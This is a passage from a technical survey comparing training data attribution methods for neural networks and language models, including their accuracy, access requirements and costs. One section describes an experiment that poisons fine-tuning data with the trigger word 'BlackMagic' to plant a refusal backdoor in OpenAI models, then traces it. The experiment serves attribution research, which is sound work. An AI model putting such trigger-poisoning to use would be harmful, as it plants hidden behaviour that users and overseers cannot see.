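Pan and colleagues tested DAUNCE on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They used 200 copies, each trained for one pass over a random 30 per cent of the images. They computed the LDS from 2,000 random halves of the data and 10,000 test images. DAUNCE scored 0.130 with correlations and 0.124 with covariances. It scored higher than LoGRA and Park and colleagues' TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection. It scored about the same as EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. The black-box version scored slightly below the original.

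The comparison favours DAUNCE in that Pan and colleagues computed each competing method's scores from a single trained model, although TRAK usually averages over several. DAUNCE's 200 copies needed as much training as 60 passes over the full dataset, and some of its advantage may come from this extra computation.

Accuracy rises quickly with the first few copies and then levels off. Pan and colleagues fitted the curve

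$$\mathrm{LDS}\approx0.16\left(1-e^{-0.085K}\right),$$

which gives about 0.09 for 10 copies and 0.16 for 50. On this curve, increasing the number from 50 to 200 adds almost nothing. The ceiling of 0.16 is approximate, since it does not match the 0.130 that they report for 200 copies elsewhere. If there is a ceiling at all, the remaining error comes from something other than having too few copies, such as the difference between brief fine-tuning and full retraining.

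They also ran remove-and-retrain tests on two open language models, using 100 copies of each and the version with gradients. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics problems, they removed the 500 to 3,000 highest-ranked examples. The retrained model failed more of the test problems it had previously solved when the examples were removed by DAUNCE's ranking than by LoGRA's. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, DAUNCE was slightly behind LoGRA when they removed 5,000 of the 20,000 examples, and ahead when they removed more, up to 17,500. Results for removals that large depend more on which examples remain than on whether the top of the ranking is right.

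### Fine-tuning access and query-only access

Pan and colleagues count both fine-tuning through an interface and query-only access as black-box access, provided that the analyst can obtain losses or token probabilities. An interface that returns only text is not enough, because the loss depends on the probabilities. DAUNCE needs copies that differ from one another, and an analyst with query-only access cannot fine-tune them. For this case, Pan and colleagues learn a different 50-token prompt for each random subset, with a search procedure that lowers the loss on the subset using only the token probabilities that the model returns. The "copies" are then one unchanged model with different prompts. The derivation above does not cover this case, because it depends on shifts in the parameters.

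They tried both approaches on three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They took 5,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and poisoned 500 of them by inserting the word "BlackMagic" at a random position and replacing the answer with a fixed refusal. Fine-tuning each model on all 5,000 examples through OpenAI's interface taught it to refuse when the word appeared. They then made 50 copies, using 512 random examples for each, and looked for the training examples most responsible for a refusal.

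For queries that triggered the refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included poisoned ones. This could be because the number of poisoned examples varies between random subsets, with a mean of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 6. Copies fine-tuned on more poisoned examples should refuse more readily, which lowers the loss on both the query's refusal and every poisoned example. This would also make it hard to tell which of the 500 poisoned examples mattered most.

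Pan and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of training data attribution on a proprietary language model, but their evidence is qualitative. They show the top-ranked examples for a few randomly chosen queries and do not check the scores against retrained models. The test is also easy, since anyone with the dataset could find all the poisoned examples by searching for the trigger word or the refusal. It covers only the 5,000 fine-tuning examples that the experimenters supplied, so it does not show that an outsider could trace an answer to OpenAI's pretraining data.

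### Training the model on the query

DAUNCE needs dozens of copies, although the same copies can serve any number of queries. An older method, Forward-INF, needs just one updated copy for each query. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They ask how the loss on a training example would change if the model also trained on the query, rather than the usual question of how the loss on the query would change without the training example. They hypothesize that the two changes are correlated.

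The influence-function estimate, $\frac{1}{n}g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$, gives a reason to expect this. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping $g_q$ and $g_i$ doesn't change the result. TracIn's dot products have the same symmetry, but the real effects are not exactly symmetric. In linear regression, the effect of deleting a training point depends on that point's leverage $h$, through the factor $1/(1-h)$. The effect of adding the query depends on the query's leverage, which is the same whichever training point is being scored. The reversed score therefore underrates outliers, as an influence function does.

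Ko and colleagues measured both effects by retraining. For logistic regression, they compared the effects of single examples on the ten highest-loss test points. For a small convolutional network, the effects of single examples were too noisy, so they used 30 groups of training images and mislabelled a different share of the images in each group, from none to all.

| Model and comparison | Correlation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
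|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single examples | Pearson | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| | Spearman (ranks) | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.807 |
| Convolutional network, groups | Pearson | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| | Spearman (ranks) | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

The logistic regression results support the hypothesis, although the rank correlations are lower than the others. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the many examples with almost the same effect, whose order is close to arbitrary. The network results are less informative than they look, because the share of wrong labels in a group affects both measurements. The measurements could therefore correlate strongly across the 30 groups even if the symmetry failed for individual images. The agreement also varied with the overall share of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation was 0.752 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, 0.970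 with 30 per cent and 0.855 with 50 per cent.

Forward-INF avoids retraining by updating the finished model on the query alone. The default update is gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at the query. The analyst then runs both models on each training example and subtracts the original model's loss from the updated model's loss. An example whose loss rises from 0.20 to 0.35 gets a higher score than one whose loss rises from 0.20 to 0.21. Gradient descent works about as well, with the signs reversed, but a query that the model already fits has a small gradient and so produces only small changes.

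The update still requires gradients for the query, but Forward-INF saves time because the training examples need only forward passes. For one image model, Ko and colleagues found that computing a gradient took up to 10.9 times as long as a forward pass and used up to 5.4 times as much memory. An analyst with fine-tuning access could probably use the descent version, since the provider would compute the gradients.

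The main test of Forward-INF was to find an exact copy of the query in the training data. On CIFAR-10, it ranked the copy first for all 20 test images and took 0.3 minutes per image. The best influence function found 45 per cent of the copies and took 15 minutes per image, and TracIn found at most 6 per cent. This shows that Forward-INF can find duplicates, but it is weak evidence that the scores match removal effects, because making a model worse at an image also raises its loss on an identical image.

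TracIn did so poorly even though its score at one checkpoint, the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's, is proportional to the change in the example's loss after a single small step. Forward-INF's advantage must therefore come from larger updates or from differences in how the methods were set up. Ko and colleagues suggest that TracIn ranked other images, often similar-looking ones, above the duplicate because their gradients pointed in a similar direction and were larger.

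#### Updating in both directions

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a method called DABGO. The method makes one copy of the model worse at the query and another better at it, using ten steps for each. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. DABGO also divides each entry of the query's gradient by an estimate of the curvature in that direction, which restores part of the Hessian correction that Forward-INF leaves out. This estimate requires computing gradients for the training data once.

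Using both directions gives a more accurate estimate of the slope, because when two copies move by equal and opposite amounts, the second-order effects on an example's loss cancel in the difference. However, taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score cannot distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

Berdoz and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg, then traced sentences the models generated back to training examples. They took one training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. On Wikipedia, a step on DABGO's top three examples changed it by 101 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent for ascent alone and 23 per cent for descent alone. BM25, a standard text search method based on matching words, reached 91 per cent and beat DABGO when they used only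 the top example.

This test suits DABGO particularly well because it measures how the query responds to a step on a training example, which by the symmetry argument is nearly what DABGO measures in reverse. A small retraining experiment on four generated texts provides more independent evidence. Removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retraining from scratch raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25 or two other methods, but four texts are too few to show how reliable the advantage is. DABGO also requires two passes over the whole training set for each query, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for industrial models.

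### Replacing gradients with differences in loss

Four more methods reduce or avoid gradient computations by comparing losses or examining the model's outputs. They differ mainly in where the comparison comes from.

*Z0-Inf* (Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar, 2025) uses checkpoints saved during training. If the parameters moved by a vector $v$ between two checkpoints and an example's loss changed by $a$, then $av/\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the smallest vector that accounts for the change. Z0-Inf uses this vector to estimate the example's gradient, then takes dot products between gradient estimates, as TracIn does with gradients. If the query's loss changed by $b$, the two checkpoints contribute $ab/\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the score. The full method averages these estimates over several nearby checkpoints.

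With 10 to 15 checkpoints, the method represents each example by 10 to 15 losses, so it misses any similarity that those losses don't reflect. Most losses fall during training, so most pairs of examples are likely to get positive scores, and only the differences between scores are informative. To measure an example's influence on itself, Kokhlikyan and colleagues use a simpler score, the variance of the example's loss across checkpoints.

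ZOIF needs only the final model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, add small random changes to the parameters and measure how the loss responds. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the average gradient over a set of queries, by multiplying each random change by the rise or fall in loss that it caused and averaging the results.
2. Use further random changes to find the direction $H^{-1}g_q$, by minimising an objective adapted from DAUNCE.
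3. Move the parameters slightly in that direction, and score each training example by the change in its loss.

The last step takes two forward passes per example. The first step is the weak point, because for a single query and a million trainable parameters, an estimate from 30 random directions has an expected cosine similarity of only about 0.005 with the true gradient. Averaging over many queries reduces the noise. He and colleagues also argue that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, so the problem has fewer effective dimensions than parameters.

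*For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) computes the gradient of the last layer from a single forward pass, using a simple formula. Let $h$ be the vector of activations that the final layer uses to predict a token. Let $e$ be the prediction error, a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities. Apart from the sign, the gradient for that token is $eh^\top$. The dot product of two such gradients is $(e\cdot e')(h\cdot h')$, and the score for two texts is the sum of these products over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. A pair adds more to the score when the model represents the two contexts similarly and makes similar errors. It adds nothing if the model already predicts either token with certainty.

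In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) do the heavy computation before any query arrives. For each training example, they continue training two copies of the finished model, one with slightly more weight on the example and one with slightly less, and store the resulting parameter changes. The score for a new query is the difference between its outputs under the two copies, divided by the difference in weight. Because the copies also train on the other data, the parameter changes approach those predicted by an influence function as the number of steps grows. Each training example's stored change is as large as the model, so 10,000 examples and a billion parameters would require storing 10 trillion numbers.

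| Method | Gradients that the analyst computes | Saved checkpoints | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAUNCE, black-box version | none | none | fine-tuning and token probabilities |
| Forward-INF | for the query | none | parameters (fine-tuning access might be enough) |
| DABGO | for the query, and once for the training set | none | parameters |
| Z0-Inf | none | several | parameters, or only losses for self-influence |
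| ZOIF | none | none | parameters |
| For-Value | none | none | final-layer activations and token probabilities |
| Ma and Nyarko | in advance, for each training example | none | parameters |

A method can avoid gradients and still need access to the model's internals. ZOIF computes no gradients, but the analyst has to change the parameters directly. For-Value needs activations, though it doesn't read or change the parameters. The black-box version of DAUNCE is the only one of these methods that its developers tested using just a fine-tuning interface, although the descent version of Forward-INF could probably work that way too.

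### Results of the forward-pass methods

Z0-Inf is most accurate when estimating an example's influence on itself. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets and compared the scores with subset averaging over 100 runs. Z0-Inf was faster than TracIn and LoGRA and agreed more closely with subset averaging on all three. Every method had much lower correlations when estimating the influence of training examples on queries, and Z0-Inf beat TracIn on two of the three datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Z0-Inf's LDS was 0.009, higher than TracIn's 0.0003 but still close to zero.

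Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the reference. Each run used 70 per cent of the data, so only about 30 of the 100 models lacked a given example. The average output of those models has a standard error of about a fifth of the spread in outputs, which is larger than most effects of single examples. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared two separate sets of 50 runs and found that they did not agree well with each other.

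He et al. tested ZOIF by using it to choose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples, fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on them and averaging the model's scores on three benchmarks. The best version of ZOIF scored 51.97, compared with 51.68 for LESS, a gradient-based selection method, and 49.70 for random selection. The difference from LESS is about the size of the variation between runs. A version without the Hessian correction (step 2) scored 51.71, while the version with all three steps scored 50.88, so the correction did not help here.

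The clearer benefit is lower memory use. On the same model, step 2 used 2.0 gigabytes, compared with 15.8 gigabytes when using gradients. Scoring the training examples took about 32 hours instead of 40, but the first two steps took longer.

For-Value is much faster. Deng and colleagues used it to select 5 per cent of the GSM8K training set for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The selection took 0.3 hours, and the resulting model answered 48.3 per cent of the test questions correctly. The best gradient-based selection took 2.4 hours and led to 42.8 per cent, while training on all the data gave 47.8 per cent. However, they chose the examples using the test questions, so it is less surprising that a small selection beat the full dataset. They also report no result for a random 5 per cent.

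In other tests, For-Value almost perfectly identified training examples of the same type as the query. This required weighting by prediction errors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of sentence-editing tasks, the area under the curve was 1.000 with the weights and 0.546 without them (chance is 0.5). But recognising the type of task is much easier than predicting the effect of removing an example, since examples of the same type can have very different effects. Deng and colleagues limit the method to fine-tuning because its derivation assumes a pretrained model can already represent its inputs flexibly.

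Ma and Nyarko compared their scores with retrained models only on a network with 110,000 parameters trained on MNIST. The LDS was 0.49, but the correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.022. On their benchmark, both figures matched or exceeded those of the best competing methods. Noise in the retrained models may explain much of the gap, because removing half the data, as the LDS does, changes a model far more than removing one example. A method can therefore predict the effects of large changes to the training set fairly well while its accuracy for single examples remains unproven.

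## Using a simpler model or data similarity in place of the model

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no parameters to fit, so it takes no time to retrain. It stores the training examples and labels a query according to the $K$ stored examples closest to it. An analyst can calculate exactly how its answer would change if any one example were removed, and use the result to estimate that example's effect on a neural network trained on the same data. Other methods score training examples by their similarity to the query or to a set of clean data, without using a classifier.

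### Exact scores for a nearest-neighbour classifier

Let $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ be the training examples in order of increasing distance from the query, and let $c_i$ be 1 if $z_i$ has the query's correct label and 0 otherwise. The classifier's score on the query is the fraction of the $K$ nearest examples that have the correct label. If one of these examples is removed, $z_{K+1}$ takes its place. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ is therefore $(c_i-c_{K+1})/K$ if $z_i$ is among the $K$ nearest and zero otherwise, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) show in *Scalability vs. Utility*.

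Shapley values are normally much harder to compute. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact shortcut. When $n$ is at least $K$, the analyst starts with the farthest example and works inwards:

$$s_n=\frac{c_n}{n},\qquad s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The farthest example affects the score only when it joins a subset of fewer than $K$ others, where it adds $c_n/K$. The Shapley value weights the $n$ possible subset sizes equally, and $K$ of them are below $K$, so the example's Shapley value is $(K/n)(c_n/K) = c_n/n$.

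The second formula compares adjacent examples in the ordering. Replacing $z_{i+1}$ with $z_i$ in a subset changes the score by $(c_i-c_{i+1})/K$ if the subset contains fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ closer examples. Under the Shapley weighting, the number of closer examples present is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $i-1$, so it is below $K$ with probability $\min(K,i)/i$.

Suppose that $K=2$ and there are four training examples, of which only the third has the wrong label. Then

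$$s_4=\tfrac14,\qquad s_3=\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=-\tfrac1{12},\qquad s_2=-\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac12=\tfrac5{12},\qquad s_1=\tfrac5{12}.$$

| Example | Label | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ (closest) | right | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| $z_2$ | right | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| $z_3$ | wrong | 0 | −1/12 |
| $z_4$ (farthest) | right | 0 | 1/4 |

The full classifier uses only the two closest examples, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so removing $z_3$ has no effect. The Shapley value of $z_3$ is still negative because $z_3$ would replace $z_4$ as a neighbor in a subset that contained only one of those two. The four Shapley values add up to 1, the score of the full classifier.

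Sorting the distances takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps. The recursion then goes through the sorted list once, in $n$ steps, so the time per query after computing the distances depends mainly on the sorting. With $K=1$ and features already extracted, Jia and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds per query for 60,000 images, 11 seconds for a million and 203 seconds for ten million. The shortcut works only if every neighbour has an equal vote. If closer neighbours count for more, Jia and colleagues' exact method takes on the order of $n^K$ steps.

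The score divides by $K$ even when a subset has fewer than $K$ examples. With $K=5$, a subset containing a single correctly labelled example scores only 0.2, although a classifier with just that example would certainly give the right label. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) instead divides by the number of neighbours available and gives the empty set the score of a random guess. This version is just as fast and was better at finding mislabelled examples on most of the paper's datasets. The difference between the two versions illustrates Diehl and Wilson's complaint that Shapley values depend on how the analyst scores training sets that nobody would use.

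### Standing in for a neural network

Nearest-neighbour classifiers often do badly on raw images, so the analyst first runs each example through a pretrained network and measures distances between the resulting activations. Jia and colleagues suggest using activations from the network under study, and choosing $K$ so that the classifier performs about as well as that network. But the network under study has already learned from every training example, a problem that also arose in Feldman and Zhang's failed attempt to retrain only the last layer. Wu and colleagues therefore require features from a network trained on a different dataset.

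In Jia and colleagues' tests, a nearest-neighbour classifier with $K=5$ and features of this kind reached 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84 per cent on ImageNet, while logistic regression reached 87 and 82 per cent. However, two equally accurate classifiers can depend on different examples. More direct evidence is that the two classifiers' Shapley values were correlated on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. Jia and colleagues warn that the nearest-neighbour values do not distinguish between nearby examples with the same label, such as $z_1$ and $z_2$ above. A neural network might learn much more from one than from the other.

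The stand-in has a better record for choosing data. Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST by their value for classifying digits from another collection, USPS, then trained a logistic regression on those with positive scores. Accuracy on USPS was 31.7 per cent with all 1,000 digits and 47.0 per cent with those selected by nearest-neighbour Shapley values. Selecting by Shapley values estimated by retraining the logistic regression gave 44.9 per cent, and selecting by leave-one-out retraining gave 29.4 per cent. From USPS to MNIST, the two Shapley methods performed almost equally.

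### LAVA and the distance between datasets

A buyer may want to value a dataset before choosing a model to train on it. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) does this by measuring the distance from the training data to a clean validation set, using a version of the Wasserstein distance. If each of the $n$ training examples is a pile of earth of weight $1/n$, and each of the $m$ validation examples is a hole of size $1/m$, the distance is the least total work needed to move all the earth into the holes.

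Moving weight from training example $z_i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, to validation example $z'_j$ costs

$$C(z_i,z'_j)=d(x_i,x'_j)+c\,W(y_i,y'_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance between features and $c$ sets the importance of the labels. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the features of training examples labelled $y_i$ and those of validation examples labelled $y'_j$. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is expensive to move anywhere. The validation dogs look similar but have a distant label, and the validation cats have a close label but look different.

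Solving this problem also produces a price $f_i$ for each training example, which is the rate at which the total cost rises when that example gains weight. Because the weights must add up to 1, any extra weight has to come from the other examples. Just and colleagues therefore compare each price with the average of the others:

$$\mathrm{value}(z_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}f_j-f_i.$$

Dual variables of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give values of 0.45, 0.30 and −0.75, so the third example is the first candidate for removal. Once the distance has been computed, the values take almost no further computation.

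These prices are exact only for small changes. Just and colleagues found that they stayed valid when an example's weight changed by about 5 to 25 per cent, but deleting an example removes all of its weight. They report that the error for a full deletion is acceptable. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, stating that Wasserstein-based methods rank examples differently from exact leave-one-out values. It uses another distance between datasets, the maximum mean discrepancy, for which a simple formula comes within an error of order $1/n^2$ of the exact ranking. Neither method retrains a model, so both rank examples by their effect on the distance between datasets, not on a model's loss.

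Just and colleagues prove that, if the model's output and loss do not change too sharply, the validation loss is at most the sum of the training loss, a multiple of the distance, and an error term. A smaller distance lowers this upper bound, but the validation loss itself may not fall.

LAVA works well for finding bad data. When Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, LAVA placed all of the noisy images among the 15,000 with the lowest values. It does less well when bad examples resemble good ones. In the first 500 images inspected, the detection rate was 94 per cent for deer hidden among trucks but about 46 per cent for cats hidden among dogs. The features in these experiments came from a network that Just and colleagues had trained on 10,000 validation images. LAVA does not require the model that will eventually use the data, but it still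 needs good features and a representative validation set.

### Scores that ignore the model

If the validation set contains only one query, LAVA transports all the training mass to that single point. It therefore ranks training examples by their distance from the query, which is ordinary similarity search. Two models trained on the same data would get identical scores even if they gave opposite answers, so the scores could not explain the disagreement. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* and regard LAVA as a tool for general data valuation.

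The objection matters less to someone buying or cleaning data, because there may be no model to explain yet. Just and colleagues argue that ignoring the model helps with cleaning, since the randomness of training can hide the effect of a bad example. Similarity search can also reduce a large corpus to a shortlist for a more compute-intensive method to score.

Similarity can also be used to show readers related training text without claiming that it caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data by similarity to the model's input and output, and states that this is "not causation". The similarities come from the model's own encoder, so the ranking still depends on the model.

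### Similarity search and gradient methods on language tasks

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues tested how much is lost by using similarity instead of gradients. They fine-tuned BERT, then a standard language model, to judge the sentiment of sentences (SST) and to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The similarity methods used Euclidean distance, dot product or cosine to compare activations from the layer before the output. The gradient methods included influence functions and dot products of gradients, with and without normalisation.

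For 100 test examples and 500 training examples, the rank correlation between similarity and gradient methods was only modest. It was much higher between gradient methods, and leaving out the Hessian hardly changed how they ranked the training examples.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked training examples for each of 50 test examples, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the original prediction fell on average. The table shows some of the results.

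| Ranking method | SST, top 50 | SST, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |

The paper's conclusion that similarity is competitive is fair for SST and for small removals on MNLI, but the best gradient method was clearly ahead for larger MNLI removals. The gradient methods in this test used only the last layer of BERT, although using the top five layers gave similar rankings.

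Similarity search also passed two other checks. The first tested whether a ranking changes when random parameters replace the trained ones, as it should if the ranking reflects what the model learned. The similarity rankings for trained and random models were almost uncorrelated on both tasks, while the influence-function rankings had a correlation of −0.30 on SST.

The other check used a known flaw in models trained on MNLI, which often decide that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For test examples with this error, a good method should retrieve training pairs with a high overlap. The average overlap in the top-ranked pair was 0.56 for Euclidean and cosine similarity, 0.43 for influence functions and 0.40 for random choice. Normalised gradients reached 0.55, so most of the difference came from normalisation. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used representations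 from a general sentence encoder without fine-tuning it, the overlap was no better than random. The useful information was in the fine-tuned model's activations, which an outsider usually cannot see.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) addresses the weakness of general encoders by training one for attribution. Its method, AirRep, adjusts a text encoder of 30 million parameters so that comparisons between texts predict the effects of training on different subsets. The encoder's training data comprised 10,000 training subsets and ten million examples, separate from the test datasets. AirRep outperformed LoGRA in Dagli and colleagues' comparison, which shows that learned similarity can beat a gradient method. However, a trained AirRep encoder takes no input from the model under study, so it gives every model the same scores.

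### Proxy models under limited access

An outsider who has the training data can train a substitute, called a proxy, for a closed model and apply a gradient method to the proxy. Zhang and colleagues consider five levels of access and assume in all of them that the analyst has the full training set.

| What the analyst has | Approach |
|---|---|
| Architecture family and output queries | Train a proxy from the same family, and also train it to imitate the model's outputs |
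| Architecture family only | Train a proxy from the same family |
| Output queries only | Guess an architecture from the task, and train the proxy to imitate the outputs |
| No access to the model | Guess an architecture from the task |
| Full design, but no computing power to train it | Use an untrained or merely pretrained copy |

They scored training examples by running TRAK on various proxies, then computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) against retrained versions of the actual model. The three models were a ResNet-9 that classified photographs of cats and dogs, a Music Transformer trained on piano music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

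| Model under study | Proxy | Relative size | LDS | LDS with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | same design | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| | logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | same design | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
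| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | same design | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | small GPT-2 trained on stories | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Zhang and colleagues advise choosing a proxy from the same architecture family and worrying less about its size. Most of the results support this, but ResNet-18 is an exception. It belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9, yet it did worse than a plain convolutional network. Sharing a broad family may therefore not be enough to make a model a good proxy.

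Training the proxies to imitate the model under study brought their outputs closer to that model's but barely changed the LDS. Models with similar outputs can have quite different gradients. For this approach, knowing a model's design helps much more than being able to query it.

Proxies did not always need training. With randomly initialised networks, TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all had an LDS above zero and found mislabelled examples better than chance. TRAK was the best of these and improved when Zhang and colleagues averaged over more networks. For GPT-2, scores from the pretrained model had an LDS of 0.182, and those from the fine-tuned model had 0.161. Training on the top 60 per cent of examples by each set of scores gave similar losses, both lower than training on a random selection.

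A possible reason is that gradients at the start of training already show which examples push the parameters in similar directions. The result makes untrained proxies useful for choosing data with little compute, but it is also a reason for caution about the LDS, since a model that has never seen the fine-tuning data can score higher than one that has. Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS tests scores against a class of training runs and cannot show whether those scores explain one trained model.

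### Nonparametric attribution for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) traces generated images to training images without using the model. Its method, NDA, uses the exact formula for the ideal noise remover for a finite training set. This formula estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, and the weights can serve as attribution scores.

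An ideal noise remover of this kind would only reproduce its training images, but real diffusion models create new ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a later theory in which the model works on small patches and treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. For a noisy patch $x_t$ from the generated image, the weight of a training patch $u$ is

$$w_t(u)=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_v\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)},$$

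where the sum covers all training patches. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level $t$ increases. At low noise, the closest patches get nearly all the weight. If two patches have squared distances of 1 and 2, the closer one gets 88 per cent of their combined weight when $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ is 0.5, but only 62 per cent when it is 2.

To score a training image, NDA follows these steps:

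1. Add noise to the generated image at five levels, and take a patch around every pixel.
2. For each patch, add up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches in the training image.
3. Sum these totals over all pixels, and average over the noise levels.

The full version also compares patches at half the resolution and combines the two sets of weights. The score is a sum over patches, so its terms show which parts of a training image match the generated one.

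Zhao and colleagues computed the LDS for 1,000 generated images per dataset, using 64 random halves of the training data and three seeds for each. CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. CLIP similarity compares images using a network trained to match pictures with captions, and D-TRAK is a version of TRAK for diffusion models.

| Method | Uses the model's gradients | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
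|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity (cosine) | no | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| NDA | no | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| TracIn | yes | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| TRAK | yes | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| D-TRAK | yes | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |

NDA was far more accurate than CLIP similarity and beat two of the three gradient methods shown. It reached between 67 and 85 per cent of D-TRAK's LDS. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes and other settings that gave the highest LDS on separate validation images, and measuring LDS required retrained diffusion models. Someone without such models would have to reuse these settings without knowing whether they suit the new data.

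In a remove-and-retrain test on 60 generated images, the 1,000 highest-ranked training images for each one were deleted, the model was retrained, and the image was generated again with the same seed. Deleting the images ranked highest by NDA changed the pixels more than deleting those ranked highest by D-TRAK, with a median distance of 8.43 for NDA and 7.68 for D-TRAK on CIFAR-2, and 14.38 and 13.18 on CelebA. Measured by CLIP similarity, D-TRAK had a slightly larger effect. The pixel measure may favour NDA because NDA also compares pixels.

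NDA gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data, and Zhao and colleagues call it a "principled guess" about how the data shaped an image. They argue that diffusion models behave similarly enough for the guess to be good. The results in the table fit that view, but they all come from U-Nets, an architecture that processes images largely through local patches. A model that combines distant parts of an image more freely would be a harder test.

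## What the methods cost in computing and storage

Retraining methods do most of their computation before the first query. The standard influence function needs only the final model, but it repeats its computation for every query. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare how the costs grow with the number of training examples $n$, the number of parameters $p$, the number of training steps $T$ and, for subset averaging, the number of models $K$.

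| Method | First query | Each further query | Extra storage | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $nT$ | $n$ | $np$ | none about the model |
| Subset averaging | $KT$ | $K$ | $Kp$ | none about the model, but results on subsets must carry over to the full data |
| Shapley, exact | $2^nT$ | $2^n$ | $2^np$ | none about the model |
| Influence function | $np$ | $np$ | none | model and loss differentiable, loss convex, training at its minimum |
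| TracIn | $npT$ | $npT$ | $pT$ | model and loss differentiable, training by gradient descent |

The rows for retraining and for gradients use different units. Hammoudeh and Lowd count a training step as a constant amount of work, so a whole training run takes $T$ however large the model is, but they count the parameters for the gradient methods. A step on a batch of $b$ examples actually takes work proportional to $bp$, so leave-one-out takes about $nTbp$. Read literally, the table puts TracIn at $p$ times the work of leave-one-out, which is badly wrong. The TracIn entry is also a worst case, which assumes a gradient for every example at every step. With ten checkpoints, TracIn computes $10n$ training gradients, roughly the work of ten ordinary passes over the data.

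The storage column is based on keeping every retrained model so that it can be reused for later queries. An analyst who records each model's loss on one query and then deletes the model needs almost no storage, but has to train all the models again for the next query. The TracIn entry is likewise based on saving a checkpoint at every step.

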